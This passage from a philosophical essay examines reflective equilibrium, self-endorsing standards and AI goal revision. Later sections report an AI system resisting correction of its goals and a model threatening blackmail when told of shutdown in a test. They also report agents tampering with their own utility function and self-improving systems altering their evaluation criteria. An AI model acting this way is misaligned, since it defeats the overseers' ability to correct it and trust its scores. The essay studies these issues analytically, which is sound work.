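DePaul defended a more radical version. A person may read Marx or Nietzsche, undergo a conversion, and reject most of what she believed before. If the new outlook convinces her on reflection, DePaul saw no reason to give the old judgments any special weight. He thought he was departing from the usual view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him close to Daniels and to Rawls, who allowed that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. Elgin asked only that people not give up their initial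 commitments without a reason.

Whether the starting judgments get a small advantage is still disputed. Such an advantage helps a decent person resist a clever argument for cruelty, but also helps a slaveholder resist a good argument against slavery. Whether it does more good than harm depends on the quality of the starting judgments, which the agent can assess only by making further judgments.

### A model with numbers

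Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced the vague words "agreement" and "advantage" with quantities that a computer can calculate. Their agent has a set of commitments, C, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, T, which is a consistent set of principles. Its initial commitments are C₀. Three measures determine how good a combination of C and T is.

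- **Account** is the degree to which the theory implies the commitments and nothing else: A = 1 − (D/N)². D is a total of penalties. The agent incurs 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that it has not yet accepted. N is the number of sentences on the topic, leaving out their negations.
- **Systematicity** rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles: S = 1 − ((P − 1)/M)², where P is the number of principles and M is the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles.
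- **Faithfulness** rewards the agent for keeping its initial commitments: F = 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number it has dropped or reversed.

The achievement function combines the three measures. With the weights used in the paper's examples, it is

Z = 0.35 A + 0.55 S + 0.1 F.

The agent first holds its commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest Z. It then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest Z. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random.

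The paper's examples use seven sentences without content, which the assistant's file can supply. The table below has the examples' logical structure, and the assistant starts with the same pattern of commitments as in one of them.

| Sentence | s1 implies | s2 implies | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: An answer should be as long as its question needs | Yes | No | No view | Accepts |
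| s2: Every answer should stay under 200 words | No | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| s3: One line is too short for the visa question | Yes | – | Accepts | Accepts |
| s4: The visa answer may run to 230 words | Yes | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| s5: The answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" should stay under 200 words | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| s6: An answer on drug doses should stay under 200 words, even without the warnings | No | Yes | No view | Rejects |
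| s7: A bedtime story should stay under 200 words | – | Yes | No view | No view |

The assistant first accepts both the 200-word limit (s2) and the longer visa answer (s4), which contradict each other. If it adopts s1 as its only principle, D is 1.6. This is the sum of a penalty of 1 for the limit, which s1 contradicts, and 0.3 each for s1 and the denial of s6, neither of which it has accepted yet. If it adopts s2 instead, D is 2.9. The first two rows below compare these theories, and the last two compare the assistant's options for the limit after it adopts s1.

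| Option | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt s1 as the theory | 0.948 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 |
| Adopt s2 as the theory | 0.828 | 1 | 1 | 0.940 |
| Then reject the limit and accept all that s1 implies | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Then keep the limit and accept everything else that s1 implies | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |

The assistant adopts s1, rejects the limit, and stops. It has given up a rule because of three case judgments, and the new rule has led it to a view about drug doses that it didn't have before.

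The result depends on the weights. If we swap the weights of account and faithfulness, to 0.1 and 0.35 respectively, the assistant still adopts s1, but it now scores higher if it also keeps the limit. It then stops with a principle that contradicts one of its commitments, and Beisbart and colleagues would not count that as an equilibrium. They observe that critics who call the method too conservative are making a claim about the weights. The dispute between Elgin and DePaul is also at least partly about the weights.

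### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues proved that the procedure always ends. No step can lower the score, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the agent cannot cycle through the same combinations forever. They then ran two sets of 500 simulations. In the first, they kept the weights above and drew the initial commitments at random. The agent finished with the highest possible score in 95% of the runs, and in 75% of those its theory implied all of its commitments and nothing else. In the second set, they reused the initial commitments from their four examples and drew the weights at random. The corresponding figures were 88% and 65%.

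The procedure sometimes misses the best result because the agent changes only one side at a time. The agent can reach a position where changing the theory alone or the commitments alone would not help, but changing both together would. Neurath's sailors may likewise have a sound ship that they could improve only by changing the hull and the rigging at once.

In another respect, the simulated agent has more freedom than the sailors. At each step it can compare every possible combination and then replace its whole theory or all of its commitments. The paper suggests that the agent could instead change only one commitment at a time. This would not change the outcome in the assistant's case, because rejecting the limit raises the score by itself, and each of the two additions that follow raises it further.

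The model covers only narrow equilibrium, although one could build background theories into the rules about what implies what. It also treats all commitments as equally firm, so a conviction about slavery would count for no more than an opinion about bedtime stories. Any serious use of the model would need commitments of different strengths, which would be easy to add, according to the paper.

### Coherent but bad

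Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a moral view. Someone might be calm, well informed and sincere, and still judge that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. If he adjusts his other beliefs to fit, he will reach an equilibrium.

In the formal model, an agent that starts with one principle and accepts exactly what that principle implies scores 1 on all three measures before it has reflected. This holds even if the principle is "Agree with whatever the user says" or something far worse.

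Defenders answer that a wide equilibrium demands more. The killer would have to consider all the arguments against his view and make it fit what he knows about people. This would rule out many bad views, but not that of someone who gave up all his other beliefs to keep his conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who can follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable results. T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher who defends the method, goes further and says we can accept that someone has conscientiously reached reflective equilibrium without accepting that he is justified. His position is reasonable, but it concedes most of what Kelly and McGrath argued.

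Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised a similar problem for Goodman in 1980. Many people believe that if a number has not come up for a long time, it becomes more likely on the next throw of the dice. They reason this way in particular cases, and many would accept the general rule if someone stated it. Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught it. On Goodman's account, the gambler's fallacy would then be a justified rule for these people.

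Stich and Nisbett proposed relying on the equilibrium of experts, but the textbook's author presumably considered himself an expert. A better reply uses background theories. The gambler also believes that past throws of the dice don't affect later ones, and he can keep a record of his throws and see that overdue numbers come up no more often than others. This reply works because the fallacy, unlike the principle that one should sometimes kill at random, makes predictions.

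### More than one equilibrium, and the order of cases

Different people may reach different equilibria, and so may the same person. One example in the formal model shows how. Suppose the assistant starts with s3 to s7, so it approves of 230 words for the visa question but wants short answers about drug doses and short bedtime stories. These judgments are consistent, but no single principle implies them all. Principles s1 and s2 do equally well, and a random choice early in the process determines which one the assistant ends up with. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues report, the agent gave up s3, reversed s4 and ended with s2.

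Rawls admitted that there might be several equilibria and set the question aside. Scanlon suggests that two people who disagree should retrace their reasoning to find where they diverged. They may have started with different judgments or considered different principles, and one of them may now see a mistake. If neither does, Scanlon is content to say that both views are equally justified. A philosopher can accept that conclusion, but the assistant has to send one answer or the other, so it would need something like Neurath's auxiliary motive.

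More awkwardly, the order in which people think about cases influences what they conclude. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save five people by causing the death of one. The order of the versions affected the philosophers' answers about as much as it affected those of other academics. The effect was no smaller when philosophers had to wait and think about different versions of the case, or when they reported expertise on the subject. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found in a 2012 study that the order of the cases also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterward.

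Defenders reply that people can treat these findings as a background theory and correct for them. But knowing about such effects does not seem to remove them, since philosophers familiar with the trolley problem showed them too. A more practical remedy is to judge the cases in several orders and give little weight to any judgment that changes. An assistant can do this more easily than a person, because it can start each time from a copy that has not seen the other cases.

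### Is the method empty?

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that people's reactions to trolley cases are poor evidence. Most people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but not to diverting it toward him with a switch. Singer thinks they react this way because their ancestors evolved among dangers at close quarters, and that this history has no moral importance. Defenders of wide equilibrium can accept his argument and revise their judgments. Singer complains that a method that can accommodate any criticism this way is "close to vacuous".

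Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but he thinks the method still rules out declaring in advance that one class of judgments is justified on some other basis, and excluding a class of considered judgments from the start. Someone who derives all of ethics from one self-evident axiom does the first, and someone who refuses to consider any intuition about cases does the second.

Reflective equilibrium forbids certain shortcuts, but it is little help to a person who has followed it and still has a conflict. Beisbart and colleagues could get definite answers from it only after choosing weights, and they leave open whether the weights should be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to each agent. The weights act as a standard for revising other standards, and they stay fixed while the procedure runs.

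### Coherence without a teacher

Gregor Betz, who co-authored the formal model, later tested a related idea on language models. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) asked why such models contradict themselves and whether they could be made consistent without outside help.

They suspected that the trouble came from learning from many people at once. Suppose three authors rank three tennis players by height. The first puts Ann above Ben and Ben above Cem, the second puts Ben above Cem and Cem above Ann, and the third puts Cem above Ann and Ann above Ben. Each author is consistent, but a two-to-one majority puts Ann above Ben, Ben above Cem, and Cem above Ann. A model that learns each sentence in proportion to how often people assert it will learn all three of these claims.

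To test this, Betz and Richardson invented a language with 200 names and two relations, which can be read as "taller than" and "smaller than". They simulated 120 groups of authors with consistent beliefs and trained a small model on each group's texts. The models' degrees of belief, measured by the probability they gave to each relation, mostly followed the authors' votes. Some models violated up to a fifth of the constraints on consistent rankings.

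The researchers then had each model train on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, the model continued sentences to which it gave a high probability. A program kept the best continuations, hid the relation words, and trained the model to restore them. In one group of models, whose training texts came from 15 authors with widely different views, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Extra training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. Betz and Richardson think self-training worked because the models had learned patterns of argument. A model would write a conclusion that followed from its earlier sentences, even if it gave that conclusion a low probability, and training on the conclusion then raised its probability.

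This is reflective equilibrium only in a thin sense, since the models had no principles separate from their other beliefs. The experiment also had no correct ranking of the players, so it could show that the models became more consistent but not that they came closer to the truth. The paper leaves open whether the procedure would work for models trained on natural language.

Later work gives some reason for optimism. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) discuss several methods that make ordinary language models more accurate without showing them any correct answers. Some of these methods have matched training on correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that they all search, exactly or approximately, for a set of answers that are jointly predictable. A set is more coherent when the probability of the first answer, multiplied by the probability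 of the second given the first, and so on through the set, is higher.

Their own algorithm revises answers in the way Neurath's sailors rebuild their boat. It picks one question, draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others, and repeats this many times, so that each answer is open to revision while the rest stay in place.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a search for coherence leads to accuracy because it draws out what the model has already learned from its original training data. Their main theorem concerns a guaranteed minimum level of accuracy, and the guarantee is best when the model's initial probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the correct answers. On questions of fact, a model trained on a large amount of human writing may come fairly close. On questions of value, the same search would presumably favour whatever people's writing makes most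 predictable, including widely shared prejudices.

### Two-way revision of written principles

Developers also use written principles to shape what models do. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method that needs no further training. Given a list of principles, the model drafts an answer, evaluates it against them, criticises it, and writes a revised version. A conflict leads to a new answer but never to a new principle, so the method covers only half of Goodman's, in which rules and judgments are each adjusted to fit the other.

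Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, similarly complains that constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, lacks a process for revising its principles. A model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a written constitution, and developers then train it on the answers that an AI system prefers. Brophy thinks this procedure already resembles wide equilibrium. Human preferences about particular answers serve as considered judgments, and tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour supply the hard cases. He wants persistent conflicts between the constitution and judgments about cases to prompt a review of the constitution, under human supervision and with contributions from people with different moral outlooks.

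He also proposes a score for how well a model's judgments, its principles and the relevant background theories fit together, which developers could monitor for signs of trouble. He warns that such a score might reduce a complicated moral theory to a crude measure. His main example raises a further difficulty. In a test in May 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 was told it was about to be shut down, and in some runs it threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. The behaviour conflicted with the principles, but that is no reason to add an exception to the rule against blackmail.

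Two-way revision therefore needs a way to decide which outputs may count against a principle. Rawls's conditions suggest one, since he excluded the judgments of people who are frightened or stand to gain. An answer produced under a threat of shutdown looks like a poor candidate for a considered judgment, while a model's objection to a principle in a calm discussion with nothing at stake looks like a better one. Brophy does not think that models make genuine judgments. In his view, it is the designers who reflect, using the model's outputs as material.

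### Endorsement that training has produced

Anthropic has since published a much longer document, *Claude's constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith were the main writers, and the company credits several Claude models as contributors. Anthropic wrote the document primarily for Claude, and explains its reasons at length because it hopes Claude will examine the values and endorse them as its own.

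In the January 2026 text, Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and says it therefore does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. It asks Claude models for feedback, including where they disagree, and says their disagreement could change its decisions, though the company still makes those decisions. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the document will change over time, but Claude has no power to amend it. This process is closer to the two-way revision Brophy asked for than a fixed list of principles would be, because the company and its models both contribute.

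Anthropic has also measured whether its models endorse the document. *Claude's Constitution*, an independent summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which four Claude models read the full text. Each was asked 25 times whether it endorsed the document, what it would change, and which provision was weakest. Mythos Preview began its answer with yes all 25 times.

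If training has given a model both a set of principles and the case judgments that follow from them, the two agree, and they would score highly on the formal model of reflective equilibrium. But the same problem arises as with background theories that rest on the judgments they are supposed to support. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training data and to rank responses. The judgments Claude might use to test the constitution therefore come partly from the constitution itself, and successful training would make the two agree whether the constitution's values were good or bad.

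People also get their values from an upbringing they did not choose, and few philosophers think this alone makes their reflection worthless. Children meet other families, read books their parents dislike, and live with the results of what they were taught. Claude's original training data plays a similar role, since human writing contains arguments against almost any value one could put in a constitution. Some of Claude's judgments may therefore be independent of the document, but we can't tell how many from its agreement.

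Researchers could help find out whether a model's endorsement of its constitution reflects the document's quality by training copies of one model on different constitutions, including some with provisions most people would think bad. They would then ask every copy about every document. If each copy endorsed its own constitution 25 times out of 25, endorsement would be almost no evidence of quality. If the copies still objected to the bad provisions in their own documents, those objections would be worth taking seriously, because the copies would have raised them despite training that pushed the other way. For the same reason, Claude's answers about which provision is weakest are probably more informative than its answers about whether it agrees with the document.

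The political theorist Alice Baderin argues that philosophers should test their principles against the public's judgments about particular cases, because philosophers' own judgments are seldom independent of their theories. Anthropic could likewise ask people who have never read the constitution to judge the cases it is meant to cover. They would have their own biases, but not ones that came from the document being tested.

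## Whether a standard can recommend its own replacement

When a Claude model reads its constitution and endorses it, the model is judging the document by standards the document helped to form. It would be odder for an agent to judge, by its own standard, that a rival standard was better. The agent would then have to decide how to respond to that judgment. Philosophers have studied this problem most precisely for methods of forming beliefs, where everyone can at least agree that the aim is accuracy.

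### Methods that rank themselves first

An inductive method is a systematic way to decide how strongly to believe something on given evidence. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the American philosopher David Lewis asked how anyone could choose one. People want the most accurate method, but to identify it for certain they would already have to know the right answers. They can only estimate each method's accuracy, and they need an inductive method to do that. Lewis compared them to shoppers in a world where every consumer magazine also ranks the consumer magazines, so a shopper has to decide which magazine to believe before she can use its ranking.

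Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. The estimate depends on which rivals are compared, the measure of accuracy and the evidence so far, so a method that is immodest now may not remain so.

Lewis argued that nobody should settle on a method that lacks this property. Someone who trusts such a method must also trust its estimate that a rival is more accurate, so she should switch to the rival. If the rival's estimates favour another method, she should switch again. If three methods each rank the next one highest, and the last ranks the first highest, she would never stop switching. He concluded that immodesty is a necessary condition for "stable trust".

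The Princeton philosopher Adam Elga thinks that a method that ranks a rival above itself has a worse fault than instability, because it can give incompatible instructions. He argues this in "How to Disagree about How to Disagree", a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), using a version of Lewis's magazine example. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X, but also tells them to follow *Smart Shopper* instead, which recommends only toaster Y. A reader who trusts *Consumer Reports* cannot follow all of its advice, since it tells her directly to buy only X and, by referring her to *Smart Shopper*, to buy only Y.

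Inductive methods can go wrong in the same way. Suppose method M prescribes belief X for anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, and method N prescribes an incompatible belief Y for the same observations. If M also prescribes switching to N as soon as one sees lightning, then a follower of M who sees lightning and then sees a rainbow has to believe X and has to believe Y.

Elga discusses conciliatory views of disagreement, on which people should move some way toward the opinion of a respected friend who disagrees with them. Many respected people reject these views, so anyone who applied a conciliatory view to itself would have to start abandoning it. The philosopher Brian Weatherson raised the same difficulty for the version that gives a friend's opinion equal weight, since friends disagree about that version too. Elga's solution is to exempt conciliation itself, while remaining conciliatory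 about subjects such as the weather and politics.

Elga defends this apparent special pleading by arguing that everyone who gives advice has to make the same exception. He imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. The editors can answer that they offer their toaster ratings as good ones, and can't do so while claiming that contrary ratings are better.

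Elga restricts the argument to fundamental methods, those that no other method governs or evaluates. The editors could easily drop their rule for testing toasters if their more general rules about testing showed it was poor. Most lines of the assistant's file are like the toaster rule. Line 2, on length, for example, can be evaluated using the other lines. Line 5 is harder to apply to itself because it is closer to fundamental.

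The argument also allows a change that is built into the method. The editors might write that their toaster ratings hold until December and that readers should follow *Smart Shopper* after that. This is not contradictory, because the editors have withdrawn their own advice for January. A reader who obeys them is following a single policy with two stages, and that policy does not rank a rival above itself. A fundamental method can therefore include instructions to act differently later, but it cannot imply that it is mistaken and also remain in force.

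### Bad rules that approve themselves

Immodesty does not show that a method is any good. Lewis borrowed an example from the philosopher Stephen Barker, in which a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees that the answer is yes.

How many methods are immodest depends partly on how one measures accuracy. Suppose a forecaster's method gives a 70% chance of rain. She scores a forecast x by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The error she expects is

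0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x².

A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from her own forecast of 0.7, 0.25 from a rival's forecast of 0.5, and 0.30 from a rival who is certain of rain. No other forecast has a lower expected error than her own. But by the same calculation, a forecaster who thought the chance of rain was 5% would find that no forecast does better than 0.05. If the first forecaster uses the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she expects an error of 0.42 from her own forecast and only 0.30 from the rival who is certain. Her method now recommends a rival because she scores errors differently, although she has learned nothing new about the weather.

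Lewis tried the requirement on a family of methods described by Carnap, Neurath's old opponent in the argument over protocol statements. Suppose someone has examined s things, of which sᵢ belong to kind i, and there are k kinds altogether. Carnap's λ-methods give the chance that the next thing belongs to kind i as

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

It is as if the observer had added λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds, to the real ones. A larger λ therefore means more caution. After three red balls and one white, the chance of red on the next draw is 3/4 if λ is 0 and 2/3 if λ is 2.

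Measuring accuracy by squared error, Lewis derived that exactly one λ-method is immodest on any given evidence, which seemed to give him a way to choose among them. But if everything observed so far belongs to one kind, or if nothing has been observed, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0. After a single red ball, that method assigns probability 1 to the next ball being red. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and proposed to look for another measure of accuracy.

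Stephen Spielman objected in 1972 that Lewis had set up his equations wrongly, and that a corrected version makes every admissible λ-method immodest. If he is right, requiring immodesty doesn't help in choosing among them, whereas on Lewis's calculation it sometimes leaves only a terrible method.

A rule that predicts the future will reverse the past shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a woman has drawn three red balls and six white ones. A standard rule from the French mathematician Laplace, which predicts more of the same, gives the chance of red on the next draw as (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. She swaps the counts, which gives (6 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 7/11. Her forecasts then fail nine days in a row, while forecasts made with Laplace's rule succeed every time. When she applies her rule to this record, it gives her own method a 10/11 chance of succeeding tomorrow and Laplace's a 1/11 chance.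 Laplace's rule reverses those two numbers, so each rule gives itself the higher chance of success on the same evidence.

Her rule is reasonable in some settings. If the balls come from an urn that began with ten red and ten white, and nobody puts them back, seven of the remaining eleven are red and her answer is correct. Which rule works depends on what the world is like, and she can't find that out without some rule for learning from what she has seen. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon traces this difficulty to David Hume, who asked how we acquire knowledge of things nobody has observed.

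### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, discusses such reasoners in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). When asked why they keep using a rule that never works, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Yudkowsky does not claim to have an argument that would convert them. He suggests that one possible lesson is not to start with a stupid rule. He considers this useful advice but doubts it will satisfy philosophers.

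Yudkowsky keeps asking for justification and uses his present mind to answer, since he has no other. He asks how well his brain works in practice, on which problems, and how it could have come to work. Natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna, which gives him reason to distrust it in mathematics, but selection would also have removed brains that learned nothing from experience.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a sheet of paper that has two sentences on it. The first says that everything on the sheet is true, and the second that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Anyone who believes the first has to believe the second, but there is no plausible account of how the paper could have come to be right, since nobody measured the mass. He argues that people can use their reasoning to examine that same reasoning without declaring any part of it beyond question. He thinks religious believers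 who lose their faith do so by noticing, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered, rather than by starting from a neutral position.

The believers are in the same position as Neurath's sailors, and the example does show that people can reject a central standard from within. They could do so because they expected their prayers to have effects and could notice when those effects didn't occur. Believers who expected no effects from their faith would have had fewer failures to notice.

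We can test Yudkowsky's reply by asking whether each self-assessment could have turned out differently. The sheet of paper's endorsement of itself would read the same whatever helium weighed. The fortune-teller has no reason to think that an unreliable ball would have shown her a no. Laplace's rule, by contrast, would assign a lower probability to its own success after a long run of failures. This difference is a good reason to distrust the paper and the crystal ball.

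It does not expose the woman who expects reversals. If her forecasts began to succeed, her rule would lead her to trust it less, so her assessment could also have turned out differently. She can even use the story about natural selection, arguing that selection has removed brains like hers until now and so will probably favour them from now on. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he wants to get things right and never promised to persuade everybody. That is a sensible attitude for someone whose starting standards are roughly sound, but it does not help someone find out whether her own are.

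### Why an agent would protect its goals

A bad goal is harder to detect than the woman's bad forecasts. An outsider can at least see the forecasts fail, but the agent uses the goal to decide what counts as failure.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect whatever goals it has. An agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its present goal. If that goal were replaced, the agent's later actions would probably serve it less well, so the agent will usually avoid the change. Omohundro called this a drive, meaning a tendency that appears unless something explicitly counteracts it. The argument does not require the agent to be fond of its goal or afraid of change.

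Omohundro did not think goals would stay exactly as their designers wrote them. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), a transcript of his lecture, he claims that self-improving systems will want to make their goals clearer. If a designer wants a program to play both chess and checkers, the program has to decide how much each game matters. It can record the decision in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. But the designer may never have considered how many games of checkers are worth a game of chess, so a program that clarifies its goals may have to add something to them.

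### Three agents and an offer to switch

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In the model, the agent and its environment take turns. With each action, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In another version, it instead chooses its next policy, the rule for picking an action based on everything that has happened so far. A utility function u scores each step from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

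The agents differ in how they calculate Q, the value of an action at time t. E stands for the expected value, and V for the value of everything that follows.

- **Hedonistic**: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV]. The agent scores each step by the goal it will have by then.
- **Ignorant**: Q = E[uₜ + γV], where V assumes that the present policy will go on choosing the actions. The agent scores the future by its present goal but doesn't foresee that a change will affect its behaviour.
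- **Realistic**: Q = E[uₜ + γV], where V assumes that the new policy will choose the actions. The agent scores the future by its present goal and does foresee the effect of a change.

Suppose the assistant will answer ten questions tomorrow and may choose its goal tonight. If it keeps accuracy as its goal, eight of its answers will be accurate. If it switches to popularity, four of its answers will be accurate, and users will like all ten.

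| Agent | Value of keeping accuracy | Value of switching to popularity | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 (accurate answers) | 10 (popular answers) | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 (accurate answers) | 8 (accurate answers, as it expects to behave as before) | Either |
| Realistic | 8 (accurate answers) | 4 (accurate answers) | Keeps accuracy |

The hedonistic agent compares eight of one thing with ten of another. It would do just as well with a goal that every possible answer satisfies, since even nonsense would then score ten out of ten. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a hedonistic agent, the best choice is a utility function that gives 1 to everything, which earns the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ). Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can reset its utility function to always return 1 by typing a command instead of a move,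 after which it has no reason to play chess.

A similar mistake can occur in systems that people are building now. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI systems that make lasting changes to themselves. It warns that when such a system can also revise the criteria used to evaluate it, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the score measures. Developers can make this mistake by comparing scores from before and after the change as if both measured the same thing, even if the system does not want high scores in the way a hedonistic agent does.

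The ignorant agent scores the options by the right goal but mispredicts the result of switching. It expects to give eight accurate answers whether or not it switches, so it may switch for no reason and then give only four. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who assume an agent's actions can affect only the outside world are likely to build such agents.

For the realistic agent, they prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal, and consider a successor that would act worse after some observation that might occur. Choosing that successor lowers the value of the current action, so an optimal policy will not choose it. The chosen successor must therefore also be optimal, and the same argument applies to each later policy. The agent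 may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which left open the possibility that other optimal policies do so harmfully.

A realistic agent would protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose an assistant that aims at accuracy gives five popular answers out of ten. A realistic assistant that aims at popularity will compare the ten popular answers it would give by keeping its goal with the five it would give after switching to accuracy, and it will refuse to switch. Each assistant keeps the goal it started with, much as each of the two rules for drawing balls passed its own test. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

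### When a goal does recommend another

The theorem assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. An instruction file that other people can read may break this assumption. Suppose a publisher opens its archive only to assistants whose files put popularity first, and access would let such an assistant give nine accurate answers instead of four. An assistant that cares only about accuracy and foresees all this should switch to putting popularity first, because nine is more than eight.

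So a goal can recommend its own replacement without inconsistency. *Consumer Reports* contradicted itself because it told readers to trust contrary advice. The assistant concludes only that having another goal would be useful, not that popularity matters more than accuracy. The calculation may still miss a risk. If the publisher closes the archive a week after the switch, the assistant will no longer have any reason of its own to go back.

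Such bargains are rare. Most reasonable changes of standard happen in less exotic ways, and in each of them something else stays in place.

### A standard that was only a means

An agent can drop a standard without conflict if it held the standard only for the sake of something else, as the assistant may hold line 2 for the sake of its readers. Realistic agents do this often. The chess program may attack in one game and defend in the next without changing its goal of winning. The purpose and the agent's way of judging what serves it stay fixed.

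It can be hard to tell which standards are means to something else. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys, and that some come to want it for itself. A miser who has reached that stage will not change his mind when shown that his savings do nothing for him. The assistant could make a similar mistake, because line 2 looks like the other lines and gives no reason for the limit. A later version that treats brevity as valuable in itself would defend the limit against evidence that the limit's first author would have accepted. The author could guard against this by including the reason: "Keep answers under 200 words, because readers tend to stop there."

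### Judgment by the agent's other standards

An agent may also value something for its own sake and still give it up because of other things it values. A woman who has always valued loyalty might stop protecting a friend who cheats his patients, because she also cares about honesty and about the patients. She can decide that loyalty matters less than she thought, or that it does not extend to this case, without concluding that it was only ever a means.

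The assistant could make such a judgment with numbers if it cared about both accuracy and popularity. Let each accurate answer count 1 and each popular answer count w. The assistant's answers are then worth 8 + 5w if it keeps aiming at accuracy and 4 + 10w if it aims at popularity. It should therefore change its aim if w is more than 0.8, meaning that it values popularity more than 80% as much as accuracy.

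Here the weight w stays fixed. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the utility function already contains all such weights, so a realistic agent that changes its aim for this reason has not changed its utility function. People seldom have all their weights settled in advance. The woman probably had no settled view of how much loyalty was worth until her friend's conduct made her form one. She had to work it out from her judgments about this case and others, as in the search for reflective equilibrium, and she may have relied on some of those judgments without examining them.

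This kind of revision is the closest to Neurath's repairs, and it requires more than one final value. An agent whose only final goal is popularity has no other standard by which to criticise that goal. It may find better ways to please people, but it will never conclude that it should care less about pleasing them. An agent with several final values can use the others to criticise each one, although it will also have more conflicts to settle.

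### Preferences about preferences

People sometimes reject a desire because they do not want to be moved by it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this central to his account of persons in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Above all, he wants not to act on his desire for it. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who follows whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is. The unwilling addict would welcome a treatment that removed his craving without satisfying it.

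Keith Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, connects this kind of self-criticism with Neurath in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He thinks genes and culture have given people some goals and beliefs that don't benefit them. Some ideas spread because they are easy to pass on, whether or not they help the people who hold them. Stanovich proposes that people inspect what they have absorbed the way Neurath's sailors repair their ship, and that they inspect science and logic in turn. He calls this a Neurathian bootstrap. He argues that the more thoroughly people test their goals and beliefs against each other, the more confident they can be that none are harmful.

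The theorem about realistic agents does not apply to an agent with preferences of this kind. Everitt and colleagues assume that utility functions ignore the agent's modifications, so none of their agents can care which utility function it has. Suppose instead that an assistant aims at popularity but would rather not have that aim, and that losing it is worth as much to the assistant as six popular answers. Keeping the aim is worth 10 popular answers. Switching to accuracy is worth 11, made up of the 5 popular answers it would still give and the 6 that losing the aim is worth, so the assistant switches. Like a realistic agent, it judges the change by its present preferences, but these include a preference about its own aim.

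The second-order preference stays fixed, and it may be the worse of the two. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery because he likes him. Huck has learned that this is theft from Jim's owner, and he is ashamed of being too weak to turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality. If Huck could have edited his own desires, he might have removed his sympathy for Jim with a clear conscience.

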